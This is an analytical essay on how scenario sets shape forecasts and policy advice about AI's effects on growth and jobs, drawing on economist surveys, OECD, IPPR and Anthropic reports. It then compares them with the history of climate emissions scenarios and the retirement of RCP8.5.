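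Assuming 2 percent growth before the Anthropic Institute's model starts in mid-2026, its modest, substantial and extreme scenarios imply growth of roughly 2.3, 3.6 and 7.9 percent a year over the same five-year period. The economists' forecast for the rapid scenario is therefore slightly below the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario, although the rapid scenario has more capable AI than the extreme one and adds robots. The economists' typical upper estimate for the rapid scenario, which they gave growth a 10 percent chance of exceeding, is 5.5 percent.

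Some of this gap comes from the dates. The rapid scenario describes the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast stops at the beginning of that year, so it covers only the period before the scenario's conditions are fully in place. The 2050 forecasts avoid this problem, but the scenarios don't describe AI after 2030, so each economist had to make their own assumptions about the next two decades of progress.

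The survey also has no scenario without AI, so Karger and colleagues use the slow scenario as the baseline for estimating how many jobs AI would remove. The economists expect labor force participation in 2050 to be 59.2 percent in the slow scenario and 55.0 percent in the rapid one. The difference is about 11 million people, which the paper rounds to 10 million lost jobs. But the slow scenario already includes a good deal of AI. The loss is about 19 million if measured from the 62.1 percent participation that the US Congressional Budget Office projects for the late 2040s.

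The estimate also depends on how the researchers weighted the answers. Europeans and junior economists were overrepresented, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to North Americans and to people with longer careers, and one economist could count 13 times as much as another. Without the weights, the rapid-scenario forecast for participation in 2050 rises from 55 to 58 percent, and the growth forecast rises from 3.5 to 4.0 percent.

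The medians also don't show how unsure the economists are about the rapid scenario. For 2050, their typical range for growth runs from 1 to 7 percent. Combining all the economists' ranges gives about a one-in-seven chance that labor force participation falls below 45 percent, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

### What the economists disagree about

Cunningham's review of published forecasts concluded that economists disagree mainly about how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They asked each economist for low, middle and high estimates, turned each set into a probability distribution, and combined the distributions. They then split the total variance, a measure of spread, into its sources.

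For growth to 2030, about 79 percent of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario, and another 5 percent comes from uncertainty about which scenario will happen. The rest comes from disagreement between economists, with 16 percent due to disagreement about growth in a given scenario and 0.3 percent due to disagreement about how likely the scenarios are. For participation in 2050, these two kinds of disagreement account for 40 percent and 0.2 percent.

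The method understates disagreement about AI because the researchers had full ranges only for the rapid scenario and the overall forecast, so they merged the slow and moderate scenarios. If one economist is sure of slow progress and another is sure of moderate progress, they disagree about AI, but the calculation counts the difference between their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. This probably changes little, since the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points of growth. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that separating them would move about 2 percent of the variance from disagreement about economics to disagreement about AI.

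Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two economists may read the same description and picture different technology, in which case the calculation treats their disagreement about AI as one about economics. The researchers think the effect is small because, in their written explanations, most people departed from the descriptions in the same direction, towards faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics.

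The comparison between groups supports their conclusion. AI experts and economists give almost identical odds of moderate or rapid progress, yet in the rapid scenario AI experts expect growth in 2050 to be 1.8 percentage points higher than economists do. Cunningham may still be right about the forecasts he reviewed, since Acemoglu and the AGI modellers assume different technologies. But a large disagreement remains in the survey, which holds the technology roughly fixed. A scenario set that gives each speed of AI progress a single economic outcome therefore omits most of what economists are unsure about.

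### Forecast effects of six policies

The survey also asked what each of six policies would do by 2030 if the United States adopted it, and nothing else on the list, by the end of 2026. These are the economists' median answers, in percentage points:

| Policy | GDP growth a year | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining worth up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers | +0.1 (+0.2 if progress is rapid) | +0.5 (+1 if progress is rapid) |
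| Unemployment benefits of 75% of former pay for up to 18 months | 0 | 0 |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month, paid for by a 15% sales tax (VAT) | 0 | −2 |
| A "Manhattan Project for AI" costing 0.4% of GDP a year | +0.2 to +0.3 | 0 |
| A tax on heavy users of electricity for AI, returned to consumers | 0 | 0 |
| A guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 0 | +1 to +2 |

The economists' support for these policies does not match the forecast effects. The job guarantee is forecast to raise participation the most, but only 14 percent of economists support it, compared with 57 percent of the public. Better unemployment benefits are forecast to affect neither outcome, yet 62 percent of economists support them, some because they would steady household incomes. Retraining is the most popular policy among economists, at 72 percent. Economists are almost evenly split on basic income, with 37 percent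 for and 38 percent against, while 48 percent of the public support it.

The policies' growth effects are too small to support strong conclusions. Economists forecast 3.3 percent growth under rapid progress in the main part of the survey but 3.0 percent in the policy part, where they assumed that none of the six policies existed. They thought all six unlikely to pass by the end of 2026, so the policies can hardly explain the difference. The gap may come from rounding or from different people answering, but it is as large as the biggest policy effect in the table.

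The survey asked people whether they supported each policy in general, not whether they would support it if progress were rapid. Some respondents wrote that rapid progress would make basic income inevitable, and several economists doubted that retraining could keep up with automation. So the 72 percent support for retraining is not evidence that economists would choose it in the rapid scenario, when displaced workers would need the most help.

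### The "closest match" question

Respondents estimated the chance that each description would get the most votes if a panel of experts chose the one that best fits the world at the end of 2030. The 14 percent for the rapid description is therefore not quite the probability that AI will reach the level it describes. If AI by then writes better software than any freelancer but robots still struggle in kitchens, the panel might well choose "moderate", although for an office worker the rapid scenario would have arrived. Respondents had no way to record this mixed outcome, which many of them had in mind.

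The top category, rapid, also has no upper limit, so it includes both AI that barely meets the description and AI far beyond it. Before answering, respondents saw the results of an earlier survey, whose experts had on average expected 48 percent of such a panel to choose the moderate scenario. The economists' own figure for moderate was 47 percent, which may partly reflect those results.

It is also doubtful that people can forecast well for a scenario they consider improbable. The median economist gave a 10 percent chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI can outdo the best people at most mental work, for less money, by 2030. Yet in that scenario the same economists expect unemployment of only 6 percent, and expect AI to play no part in 38 percent of work hours two decades later. Karger and colleagues suggest that the historical data shown beside each survey question may have pulled the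 answers towards past values.

But disbelief in rapid AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Economists who thought the rapid scenario more likely forecast only slightly higher growth overall. AI experts, who should find such a world easier to picture, still forecast 5.3 percent growth for it rather than 15 or 30. Slow adoption and weak links are legitimate reasons to expect modest growth even from extraordinary technology. The survey can't show how much of the low forecast comes from those reasons and how much from a failure of imagination.

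### The OECD's alternative

A paper from the OECD shows how to avoid bundling software with robots. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, score AI on nine separate abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is human level. In late 2024 AI scored 2 or 3 on all of them. They built four scenarios from published research, expert interviews and foresight methods. To make the scenarios concrete, they also projected the length of the tasks AI can finish, measured by how long the tasks take a person:

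| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Software task AI finishes half the time, 2030 | Problem solving | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at twice the 2025 length | 4 hours | 2 | 2 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 3 | 2 |
| Progress continues | Doubles at the current rate | 24 days | 4 | 3 |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | Over a month | 5 | 4 |

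Each scenario also has two variants in which some abilities advance separately from the rest. In one, "Digital-Only AI", software improves as it does when progress continues, while robots stay at level 2. That option would have been useful to Karger and colleagues' respondents.

Hobbs and colleagues justify their range partly with a historical precedent for each path. For example, the speed of passenger aircraft levelled off around 1960, and computer chips kept doubling in power for five decades. They assign no probabilities because they think the evidence they collected up to October 2025 can't rule out any of the four. The experts they consulted mostly expected something between "slows" and "continues". The paper covers only capabilities, so an economist would still have to work out how each scenario would affect output and jobs.

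### How the descriptions and forecasts have aged

AI has already surpassed parts of both sets. In the slow description, AI in 2030 rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. But Todd writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a group of famous open questions in mathematics, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Even the moderate description, in which inventions are improvements rather than revolutions, looks cautious for mathematics.

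In software, AI reached an 80 percent success rate on three-hour tasks in April 2026, and in October Todd's forecast of six-hour tasks by the end of the year seemed on track. That would put AI near the slow scenario's standard of half of all one-day jobs, though test problems are tidier than freelance work. It would also put AI past the OECD's stalled scenario, in which AI has only a 50 percent success rate on four-hour tasks in 2030. These tests don't cover robots. A panel voting today would have to average mathematics beyond the moderate scenario, software close to the slow one, and robotics that could fit any scenario.

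Todd's review compares these forecasts with events:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Software tasks done with 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | April 2026 |
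| Share of work tasks in which AI helps | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026 |

Many of the forecasts come from another panel that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, so the errors affect how far to trust its methods. Todd took part in that panel, so he is also grading himself. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports better results for a different group. Their median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two tests, fairly close on two more, and badly low only on a test of hacking skills, by 20 points. But those forecasts looked only about a year ahead, and the worst misses in Todd's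 list concern longer periods. Those misses are a bad sign for forecasts that reach to 2030, and they suggest that the 14 percent probability given to rapid progress was too low.

The economists' growth forecasts look better against the same record. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared. Karger and colleagues also compared their results with the other panel's in February 2026. The panel's members had become more confident of rapid progress by then, but their economic forecasts were hardly different.

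## How the choice of scenarios changes policy advice

The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey directly estimated the effects of six policies. Most advice on AI policy is derived less directly, from scenarios. An analyst describes a few futures, asks what would help in each, and recommends that. She can only recommend remedies for futures she has described, so her advice can change with the set of scenarios even if her model and data stay the same.

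### Eight million jobs or none

In March 2024 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a progressive British think tank, published a scenario set with two ends that could hardly be further apart. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan (2024), in *Transformed by AI*, had GPT-4 judge 22,000 tasks in the British economy and say whether generative AI could make each one at least 50 percent faster. The answer was yes for 11 percent of tasks with the AI of the time, and for 59 percent if firms connected it to their databases and let it carry out actions such as placing orders. They then ran three scenarios for each level of AI:

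| Scenario | Existing AI: jobs lost | Existing AI: GDP gain | Integrated AI: jobs lost | Integrated AI: GDP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full displacement | 1.5 million | 0 | 7.9 million | 0 |
| Central | 545,000 | 3.1% | 4.4 million | 6.3% (£144bn a year) |
| Full augmentation | 0 | 4% | 0 | 13.4% (£305bn a year) |

The three scenarios differ only in which jobs AI displaces and which it augments. Displacement means that fewer workers produce the same output, while augmentation means that everyone stays and produces more. In the central scenario, AI displaces the jobs in which it can speed up more than 40 percent of the tasks and augments the rest. The other two scenarios in effect move that threshold to 0 or 100 percent. The 40 percent threshold is an assumption, and changing it would change the 4.4 million figure.

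All three scenarios hold everything else fixed, including diffusion, which is 100 percent because firms are assumed to use AI wherever they can. At the 40 percent diffusion in the OECD's high scenario, full displacement would eliminate about 3.2 million jobs instead of 7.9 million, and full augmentation would add about 5 percent to GDP instead of 13, if both effects scale in proportion to diffusion. The worst case also assumes that displaced workers find no new work, and the best case assumes that firms sell everything their more productive staff can make, which Jung and Srinivasa Desikan themselves doubt for work such as copywriting.

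The scenarios differ only in how employers use AI, which governments might hope to influence. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan conclude that the outcome depends hugely on policy, but their choice of scenarios made that conclusion almost inevitable. If they had varied diffusion as well, much of the range would have come from how quickly firms adopt AI. They also don't estimate how far any policy would move the economy from one scenario towards another, so the gap between the best and worst cases shows only the most that policy could achieve.

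They recommend what they call a job-centric industrial strategy. It includes tax incentives for firms that use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and rules that keep people involved in tasks such as medical diagnosis. The government would also support green and social care jobs, pay for retraining, encourage shorter working hours, tax the gains from automation and strengthen social security.

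How well these policies would work depends on the scenario and on whether one assumes existing or integrated AI. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan cite an estimate that green industries could create up to 725,000 jobs by 2030. That would more than replace the 545,000 jobs lost in the central scenario with existing AI, but only a sixth of the 4.4 million lost with integrated AI, and they accept that green jobs would not be enough. Comparing only the endpoints, eight million lost jobs and none, also favours prevention over compensation, because the obvious advice is to stop firms replacing people. The central scenario has both millions of displaced workers and £144bn of extra output, so taxes and benefits matter much more.

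Most of the press coverage led with the largest of the six job figures, eight million, including Fortune's *AI apocalypse could wipe out 8 million jobs in the U.K* (2024) and Landi's story in the Independent (2024), *Up to eight million UK jobs at risk from AI, report says*. Robson (2024), in *AI 'job apocalypse' could displace eight million UK jobs, warns study*, wrote that workers could lose these jobs under current government policy, and reported that the government had dismissed the research as "hugely speculative". City AM's *AI could add £144bn to GDP over next five years* instead led with the central scenario and described its 4.4 million lost jobs as more likely, although Jung and Srinivasa Desikan give no scenario a probability.

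IPPR's press release, *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* (2024), lists all three scenarios but puts the worst one in its headline and calls it "a real possibility" if the government does nothing, so it would be unfair to blame journalists for focusing on it. In the report, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan describe the same scenario as "extreme, merely for illustrative purposes". Ten months later, in IPPR's *Government's AI Action Plan is a first step* (2025), Jung left out the central scenario and summed up the research as either eight million job losses with no growth, or no job losses with gains of up to £306bn a year.

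### Policies sorted by speed

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) sorts nine policy ideas from outside economists and lawyers by the scenario in which they would make sense. It describes the scenarios without numbers. In the moderate scenario, large parts of the workforce face measurable wage declines and job losses. In the fast one, job losses may be dramatic and inequality worsens. Anthropic does not endorse the ideas as a package, though it has long campaigned for one of them, faster permits.

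A menu like this is more useful than a pair of extremes because the reader can see which advice depends on which future. But the label "nearly all scenarios" is a strong claim that Anthropic does not test. The last column of the table is a rough test of it, using the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios for 2030 and a future in which AI permanently reduces the need for human work.

| Policy idea | Anthropic's label | Does it hold in every scenario? |
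|---|---|---|
| Grants to employers who train workers (about $10,000 a year per trainee) | Nearly all | No, it needs jobs to train people for |
| Tax breaks for retraining and keeping staff | Nearly all | No, it may tie people to jobs that are disappearing |
| Closing corporate tax loopholes | Nearly all | Yes |
| Faster permits for data centres and power | Nearly all | Probably, but it could speed up displacement |
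| Aid for workers displaced by AI | Moderate | Yes, if it grows and shrinks with displacement |
| Taxes on AI use or computing power | Moderate | No, it discourages adoption for little benefit if AI's effects are small |
| Public investment funds with stakes in AI | Fast | Only if the government starts early |
| Value-added tax (VAT) | Fast | Yes as a source of revenue, and most rich countries already have one |
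| Low-rate tax on business wealth | Fast | Unclear, since it depends on valuing businesses accurately |

The value of retraining depends on the scenario. It is little needed in the modest scenario, where office employment falls by half a percent. It is most valuable in the extreme one, where manual and service workers are in short supply and earn a third more than they would without AI. But if AI and robots could do that work too, retraining would not help. Anthropic (2026) came close to admitting this eight months later in a revised framework, warning that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a lasting one worse by tying income more closely to employment. It also called the evidence on traditional government retraining mixed, although short programmes tied to particular employers have done better.

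Anthropic supports faster permits for data centres because it needs them, but the Institute's model suggests that workers could benefit too. In both the substantial and extreme scenarios, the average wage rises when companies can build computing capacity easily and falls when capacity is scarce. However, the model fixes the speed of AI adoption in advance. If more data centres also meant faster adoption, office workers would lose their jobs sooner. Anthropic says in its revised framework that it would support rules to slow displacement if unemployment reached about 10 percent, which is in tension with building data centres as fast as possible.

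Sorting policies by scenario speed also hides how long each policy takes to work. The 2025 menu lists ideas for giving citizens a stake in AI companies only under fast-moving scenarios. The 2026 framework puts individual investment accounts, which could hold shares in AI companies, in its mildest category, because the accounts take years to grow and are worth little if the government waits until people need them. The same reasoning applies to unemployment insurance, whose computer systems were overwhelmed in many American states during the pandemic. Repairing those systems costs little in a calm decade, but the work can't be done quickly once conditions worsen.

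The revised framework replaces the three speeds with three levels of unemployment: about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and above historical peaks. Officials can at least measure these. But the extreme scenario's 11.9 percent unemployment is above the annual peak after 2008 and far below that of the 1930s, so it could fall in either of the top two categories. The problem is worse if wages are fully flexible. Unemployment in the extreme scenario is then only 3.1 percent, lower than without AI, so the economy counts as normal even though office workers earn 42 percent less than they otherwise would. Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages and labour's share of income, but gives no thresholds for them.

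### The combination left out of the headlines

The Anthropic Institute's scenario set supports a hopeful conclusion about redistribution. Korinek and colleagues find that in the extreme scenario, the economy gains almost three times what cognitive occupations lose in pay. Making up the loss would take about 9 percent of GDP, close to what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. They point out that no country has made transfers on that scale in response to new technology.

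The same calculation works for every scenario. Without AI, labour receives 60 percent of income and cognitive occupations receive 62.4 percent of that, so their pay is 37.4 percent of GDP. In the substantial scenario, their pay falls by 4.6 percent, or 1.7 percent of GDP, while GDP rises by 8.3 percent, so the loss equals about 21 percent of the gain. In the extreme scenario, their pay falls by 31 percent, or 11.6 percent of GDP, which equals about 36 percent of the gain in that scenario.

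Compensation can be hard even when AI is less powerful, although these figures suggest that it becomes harder as AI becomes more powerful. The mixed case in the paper's footnote combines the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's disruption and scarce capital, and the transfer equals 84 percent of the gain in GDP.

| January 2030, as a share of no-AI GDP | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Mixed case in the footnote |
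|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in GDP | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% | 7.2% |
| Pay lost by cognitive occupations | 0.1% | 1.7% | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| Loss relative to the GDP gain | 7% | 21% | 36% | 84% |
| Total gain of everyone else | 1.7% | 10.0% | 44.0% | 13.2% |
| Loss relative to everyone else's gain | 7% | 17% | 26% | 46% |

The last two rows are there because the 84 percent is easy to misread. The gain in GDP is already net of what cognitive workers lose, so Korinek and colleagues count that loss twice when they write that compensation would consume most of the gains in such a case. Suppose cognitive workers earn $37.40 in an economy of $100, and everyone else, including the owners of capital, receives $62.60. In the extreme scenario the economy grows to $132.40, cognitive pay falls to $25.80, and everyone else receives $106.60. If the government transfers $11.60 to cognitive workers to restore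 their pay, everyone else still has $95, which is $32.40 more than before. That is the entire gain in GDP, and everyone else would keep all of it however large the transfer needed to restore cognitive pay.

The better measure of difficulty is the share of the winners' gains that the government must take. That share is 17 percent in the substantial scenario, 26 percent in the extreme one and 46 percent in the mixed case. So compensation is possible in the mixed case, but much harder than in the other three.

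This is because automating a task moves all of its pay to the owners of the machines, while only the saving is new wealth. To a first approximation, for every dollar that AI saves, 83 cents of pay moves from workers to owners in the modest scenario, $1.25 in the substantial one, $1.13 in the extreme one and $2 in the mixed case. The figure is lower in the extreme scenario than in the substantial one, despite far more automation, because each automated task saves much more.

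Scarce capital accounts for part of workers' losses. In the substantial scenario, workers as a group gain income worth about 0.8 percent of GDP. If capital is scarce and nothing else changes, they instead lose about 1.4 percent of GDP. Adding the extreme scenario's disruption raises the loss to 4.3 percent.

The calculation treats the pay of cognitive occupations as the income of cognitive workers, although some of those workers have moved to other jobs and earn wages there. Counting their new pay would cut the transfer by nearly two thirds in the substantial scenario, about a third in the extreme one and perhaps a quarter in the mixed case, which would make the mixed case stand out even more. The model also leaves out policy responses, as Nolan notes, and the drop in spending after layoffs, so the calculation assumes that taxing the winners does not shrink their gains and that layoffs do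 not cause a recession.

A policymaker who had seen only the three headline scenarios would probably plan to let AI spread and share the proceeds later. That is good advice for the extreme scenario, in which slowing AI down would sacrifice a lot of output. In the mixed case, slowing it down would sacrifice much less, so it makes more sense to discourage automation that saves little, build more computing capacity and help people change occupation. In IPPR's full displacement scenario, the limit of this pattern, GDP doesn't rise at all. The winners gain only what the displaced workers lose, so full compensation would take 100 percent of the gains.

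IPPR's central scenario is not much easier than the mixed case. If the 4.4 million lost jobs had paid £30,000 a year, roughly typical for Britain at the time, the lost pay would be £132bn, against a GDP gain of £144bn. To replace that pay, the government would have to recover nearly half of what everyone else gained. Most newspapers passed over this scenario, although it raises the harder question about taxes.

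Existing taxes would not cover the transfer either. According to the 2026 Anthropic framework, the United States taxes labour much more heavily than capital, so revenue lags when income shifts from labour to capital. Suppose the government collects 30 percent of labour income and 15 percent of capital income (invented rates). In the extreme scenario, it would automatically receive extra revenue worth about 4.9 percent of no-AI GDP, or two fifths of the transfer. In the mixed case, it would receive 0.4 percent, or about a fourteenth of the transfer. Yet Anthropic's 2025 menu reserves its broadest new taxes for fast-moving scenarios. For moderate scenarios, it lists aid for displaced workers, with a suggested starting budget of $700 million a year. In the substantial scenario, 1.7 percent of GDP would be around $500 billion a year in today's economy.

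### The case for a few simple scenarios

Most readers can keep only three or four futures in mind. The Anthropic Institute's model has seven inputs that differ between scenarios, and giving each one three values would produce 2,187 combinations, even with the supply of capital and the speed of wage adjustment held fixed. That is too many to debate in a parliament or a newspaper. With the labels "modest", "substantial" and "extreme", readers can also see how big the change might be, which is what most of them ask first.

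A more serious defence of moving the inputs together is that they may rise together in reality. Anthropic reported in its 2025 paper that people were increasingly handing whole tasks to Claude instead of working through them with it, and expected this to accelerate as models became able to work alone for longer. If so, capability and the automation share belong together, and a set that combined very capable AI with little automation would waste the reader's time. Mixed cases are also open to abuse, because with thousands of combinations an advocate can nearly always find one that supports the policy she already wanted.

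This defence does little to rule out the mixed case, which pairs a high automation share with a moderate gain per task. Something like that pairing already exists. About three quarters of the use of Claude through other companies' software looks like automation, while the gains measured in workplaces are still close to the moderate level. The supply of capital depends on chip factories, power lines and building permits, and there is no obvious reason for it to be plentiful whenever AI is only moderately good. Analysts can justify leaving out many combinations when inputs rise together, but they have to make that argument for each pair of inputs, and Korinek and colleagues do so for hardly any.

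A sensible compromise is to keep the three simple scenarios and add a fourth in which the advice drawn from those three does badly. Analysts have methods for searching all the combinations for such a case, which leave advocates less room to pick a favourite. Korinek and colleagues had already run the mixed case, so they could have put it in their main table without searching.

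## Climate emissions scenarios and the retirement of RCP8.5

Climate scientists have been choosing small scenario sets for much longer than economists who study AI, and in 2026 they dropped their highest scenario. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, designed seven emissions scenarios for the next generation of climate models and judged the previous generation's highest scenario, an updated version of RCP8.5, implausible. RCP8.5 dates from 2011 and assumes that the world burns coal on an enormous scale. It was meant as a worst case, but many researchers used it as a description of where the world was heading. The energy analyst Michael Liebreich, in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, counts 105,000 papers that mention it and suspects that perhaps most of them use it inappropriately.

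### How a model turns assumptions into emissions

A climate scenario needs a figure for each year's emissions of carbon dioxide (CO2) and other greenhouse gases, usually up to 2100. The figures come from an integrated assessment model, a computer model that links the economy, energy use, emissions and climate. Its logic resembles this formula:

CO2 emissions = population × income per person × energy used per dollar of income × CO2 released per unit of energy

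The modeller takes population and income from a storyline, a written account of how societies might develop. The model uses these to estimate energy demand for heating, travel and industry. The modeller also supplies the cost of each technology, the amount of coal, oil and gas that companies can extract at each price, and any climate policy, often as a tax on carbon. Many models then calculate the cheapest mix of fuels and power plants that meets the demand. The model's total emissions come from that mix and from farming and forest clearance.

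Suppose, using invented numbers, that by 2100 population grows by 20 percent, income per person triples and energy use per dollar falls by 60 percent. Energy use then rises by 44 percent. If each unit of energy releases half as much CO2 as today, emissions fall by 28 percent. If coal displaces cleaner fuels and each unit releases 25 percent more CO2, emissions rise by 80 percent. The CO2 released per unit of energy depends heavily on what the modeller assumes about the future cost of coal and solar power, so the argument over RCP8.5 is largely about those assumptions.

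Climate modellers then use the emissions to calculate warming. Their most detailed models simulate the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice, and take so much computing time that each research centre can run only a few scenarios. The centres therefore agree on a common set through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), now in its seventh round. Economists can rerun a model of AI's economic impact thousands of times with little computing time, so they keep their scenario sets small mainly for the reader's sake.

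### Scenarios without odds

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 emissions scenarios. Six modelling teams had built them around four storylines, which differed in whether countries moved closer together or further apart and whether they put economic growth or the environment first. None included climate policy. The IPCC described all 40 as equally sound and assigned them no probabilities. In its 2001 report, it used them to project warming of between 1.4 and 5.8°C by 2100, without saying which part of that range was more likely.

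The climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, objected that people who plan sea walls or climate treaties have to judge how likely 5.8°C of warming is compared with 2°C. If the experts withhold their odds, less informed users will supply their own. Many will treat every scenario as equally likely, so their answer will depend on how many high and low scenarios the experts included.

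Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to build the scenarios, replied a few weeks later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that scientists can estimate odds for a physical system from measurements and known laws, but that emissions in 2100 depend on choices people have yet to make. Because nobody can repeat the century to see how often each path occurs, they thought any probability assigned to a path would be an expert's opinion that looked like a scientific result.

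Schneider's critics were right that human choices have no objective probabilities, but he needed only subjective ones, which forecasters routinely give, as the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues did. The disagreement is over whether experts' unreliable probabilities do more harm than the worse ones users would come up with themselves. Climate adds another difficulty, because the chance of high emissions depends partly on whether governments act. A government that uses this probability to decide whether to act is relying in part on a forecast of its own decision.

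Granger Morgan and David Keith (2008), in *Improving the way we think about projecting future emissions of greenhouse gases*, criticised the use of detailed storylines in emissions scenarios. Storylines help analysts keep their assumptions consistent, but they can also make a future seem more likely than it is. Psychologists have found that people judge a detailed story more likely than a bare event, although adding details cannot raise the probability. "Coal use rises fivefold" must be at least as likely as "oil runs short, countries make motor fuel from coal, and coal use rises fivefold", but the second is easier to believe. Morgan and Keith argued that people who have worked through a few vivid stories also neglect futures that nobody has written up, and become too confident that the set covers everything. They favoured explicit probabilities for the quantities that matter to a decision.

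### Four pathways and one worst case

The NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026) recalls in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* that the IPCC wanted the next set to span the published literature, but that the modellers did not have time to build new scenarios from scratch before the climate models had to run. They decided to pick a few greenhouse gas pathways first and work out later which social and economic conditions could produce them.

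Climate researchers chose four levels of radiative forcing for 2100 and a published scenario to represent each. Radiative forcing measures how far human activity has upset the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. The levels were 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5, and the scenarios became the "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs. The 8.5 in RCP8.5 is the forcing in watts per square metre, but many people misread it as degrees of warming.

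Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, put RCP8.5 at around the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available to researchers at the time. In RCP8.5, global CO2 emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. About nine in ten published no-policy scenarios had lower emissions, but that doesn't mean RCP8.5 had a one-in-ten chance of happening. The published scenarios weren't a random sample of possible futures, and all of them assumed that governments would adopt no climate policy for a century.

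Many papers called RCP8.5 "business as usual", a mistake that Hausfather and colleagues partly blame on poor communication between the energy modellers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. The make-up of the set encouraged the mistake because the other three pathways all involved some climate policy, so researchers who wanted to show what would happen without any had only the most extreme case to use. High forcing also produces effects large enough to stand out clearly from natural variation in the weather.

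The label looked plausible in 2011. Global emissions had grown by 30 percent in a decade and coal use by nearly 50 percent, according to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*. Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, then flattened, and have since been closer to RCP4.5.

The mislabelling of RCP8.5 bears on the 2001 dispute. The designers gave no odds, and thousands of users supplied their own, treating an extreme case as the expected one, much as Schneider predicted. But the designers had described RCP8.5 as a high-end case, and users who ignored that description might have ignored a probability too.

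### The return to coal

*Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?* (Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, 2017) traces the return to coal in many scenarios to an old assumption about mining. Modellers started from estimates of all the coal in the ground and assumed that companies would learn to extract it ever more cheaply. In the model behind RCP8.5, investment costs for coal keep falling while solar, wind and nuclear power stop getting cheaper. The model therefore uses coal for almost everything, including motor fuel when oil runs short.

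Ritchie and Dowlatabadi judged scenarios of this kind "exceptionally unlikely", in a passage reproduced in *The battle for climate science and policy past and why it matters*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. They wanted researchers to stop prioritizing RCP8.5 and using it as a policy benchmark. Four years later, in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, Pielke and Ritchie (2021) called the misuse of outdated scenarios "pervasive and consequential". They compared it to a known failure in breast cancer research, where flawed studies stayed in the literature and kept misleading scientists.

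Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters brought a milder version of the criticism to a much larger audience with *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), in *Nature*. They asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that it grew less plausible every year as clean energy became cheaper. Twenty years after Schneider's complaint, advice to planners began to include rough likelihoods in words, though these did not come from the scenarios' designers. A chart from the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian research centre, labels the successor to RCP8.5 "highly unlikely" and includes a warning that people often wrongly use it as business as usual.

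Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the scenario in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020), finding that it had matched total emissions since 2005 to within 1 percent. They argued that it was also the best match up to 2050 under current and announced policies. Comparing totals is sensible because warming depends on the total CO2 released, but totals are slow to show a change of direction. If one path stays flat for ten years while another grows by 2 percent a year, their annual emissions end up 22 percent apart, but their ten-year totals differ by only 12 percent. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match relied on highly uncertain estimates of emissions from cleared land, and that fossil fuel emissions alone had already dropped below the pathway.

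The IPCC came to accept the critics' view in its next assessment. Its 2021 report on climate science described such high emissions as unlikely given recent changes in the energy sector, and its 2022 report on cutting emissions cautioned that RCP8.5 was not a typical business-as-usual projection. But the 2021 report still used the updated version of RCP8.5 for the upper end of its temperature projections, so many readers saw the highest projection without the caution about the scenario behind it.

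### Pairing storylines with levels of warming

The shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs), published in 2017, added the social and economic assumptions in the form of five storylines. SSP1 describes a world that turns towards sustainability, SSP2 a continuation of current trends, SSP3 rivalry between regions, SSP4 deep inequality and SSP5 rapid growth on fossil fuels.

Researchers combine the storylines and forcing levels in a matrix. To pair SSP2 with 4.5 watts per square metre, for example, a modeller first runs SSP2 without climate policy, which gives a higher level of forcing, then raises the carbon price in the model until forcing falls to 4.5. The price needed is a measure of how hard it would be for that society to reach that climate. Other researchers can then hold the climate fixed and compare how a rich, cooperative world and a poor, divided one would cope with it, or hold the society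 fixed and compare the damage at different levels of warming.

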